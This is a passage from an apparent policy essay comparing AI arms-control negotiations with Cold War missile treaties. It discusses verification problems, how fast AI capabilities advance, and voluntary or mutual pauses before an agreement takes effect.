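The Soviet Union built more SS-20s while the INF talks were stalled, but later destroyed them all. Both superpowers could already devastate each other, so a few hundred extra missiles changed little in the meantime. A capable AI model is harder to eliminate because people can copy it, and a government could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy or forgotten how to train another.

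AI also changes faster than Cold War weapons did. A new military capability then generally took about a decade to reach the field, while new AI capabilities were arriving every few months by 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. A limit chosen at the start of four years of talks could be badly out of date by the signing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that even a strict cap on training compute would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. The same paper puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so four years of talks would last almost seven times as long.

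If AI speeds up its own development, the gap could widen further, and each year of delay would do more harm than the last. According to IFP, the evidence for such a speedup was mixed in August 2026. In November, after three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

The contrast with missiles is only partial, because delay also had serious consequences in the case of MIRVs. The thirteen and a half months lost after August 1968 were the last in which a test ban could have kept MIRVs out of both arsenals.

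### Restraint before a treaty

One reply is that countries can limit themselves before a treaty takes effect. Washington and Moscow observed SALT II for almost seven years without ratifying it. Guest thinks governments frightened enough to negotiate an AI agreement might start applying it during the talks. Companies could also act on their own. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

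How much time a pause gives depends on who pauses. In Gan's example, a leader that pauses alone can stay ahead for 12 months, a quarter of Guest's four years of negotiation. A mutual pause that began with the talks would reach month 18.9 with more than two years of negotiation left. To make the pause last longer, the two sides would have to make monitoring cheaper or limit new chips during the talks.

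The other side also has to be able to check early restraint. When the arms control agency wanted to stop MIRV tests in 1969, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium "implies trust" and gives up the protections of a treaty. The objection was weak for flight tests, which American sensors could watch. It would be stronger for a promise not to train a larger model, because a government could break that promise indoors, out of view.

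*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests a stopgap agreement with a fixed time limit and a conference at the end to decide whether to extend it. Governments may find a short commitment easier to accept. But developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the time preparing to race when it ended.
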